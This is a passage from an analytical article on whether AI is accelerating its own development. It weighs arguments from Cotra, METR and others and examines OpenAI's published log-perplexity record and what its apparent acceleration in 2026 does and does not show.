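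Her third step matters most here because it means that real feedback can be present even when the rate of progress is steady, as might be true of the second company in the table of multipliers. Earlier gains help with later ones, but so far perhaps only enough to make up for the growing difficulty. Cotra thinks they could soon more than make up for it, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. For that to happen, AI's help would have to grow faster than the difficulty.

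METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects that faster engineers still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. The top half of the table for ρ covers this case. If METR is right that AI caused most of the doubling in overall progress, the doubling is evidence against the most extreme version of the objection, in which extra labour achieves nothing.

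It also matters whether one counts human or machine work. Sunehag points out that people may need less effort for each improvement while machines need more. If human effort is the limiting factor, progress then speeds up in calendar time. Something like this seems to be happening at OpenAI. A company chart described by Willison shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Unless the improvements also got much bigger or more frequent, the machines were doing more work for each one, whereas Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement requires them to do less.

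### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI, proposes tracking AI progress by how well language models predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers begin by training a model to do this on a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. A lower value means better prediction. All the models predict the same text, which comes from OpenAI's own code and wasn't in their training data.

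GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. These scores mean that the models typically assigned the right word a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.80 to 0.76 would take almost two years at the old rate and takes three months at the new one.

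Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as evidence that pretraining still brings improvements. The level alone shows this. The change in slope is also striking, since each further reduction normally takes a larger increase in computing power than the last. But two straight lines can show only that the rate went up once, because they assume that it stayed constant afterwards. The fast period had also lasted only about nine months when OpenAI published the data. Large steps had occurred before, too. The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken more than three years at the old average rate, but OpenAI released those models within about a year of each other.

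The cause of the drop can't be determined from the scores either. OpenAI may have trained much larger models in 2026, found better methods, or used more text that resembles its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. If so, better methods probably explain part of the drop, but people, rather than AI, could have found them.

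Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one it has already brought in mathematics. He describes how these advances might compound, since better pretraining would produce models that are better at finding more of them. To check whether this was happening, researchers would need to know how much computing power went into each model and which of the new methods an AI had found.
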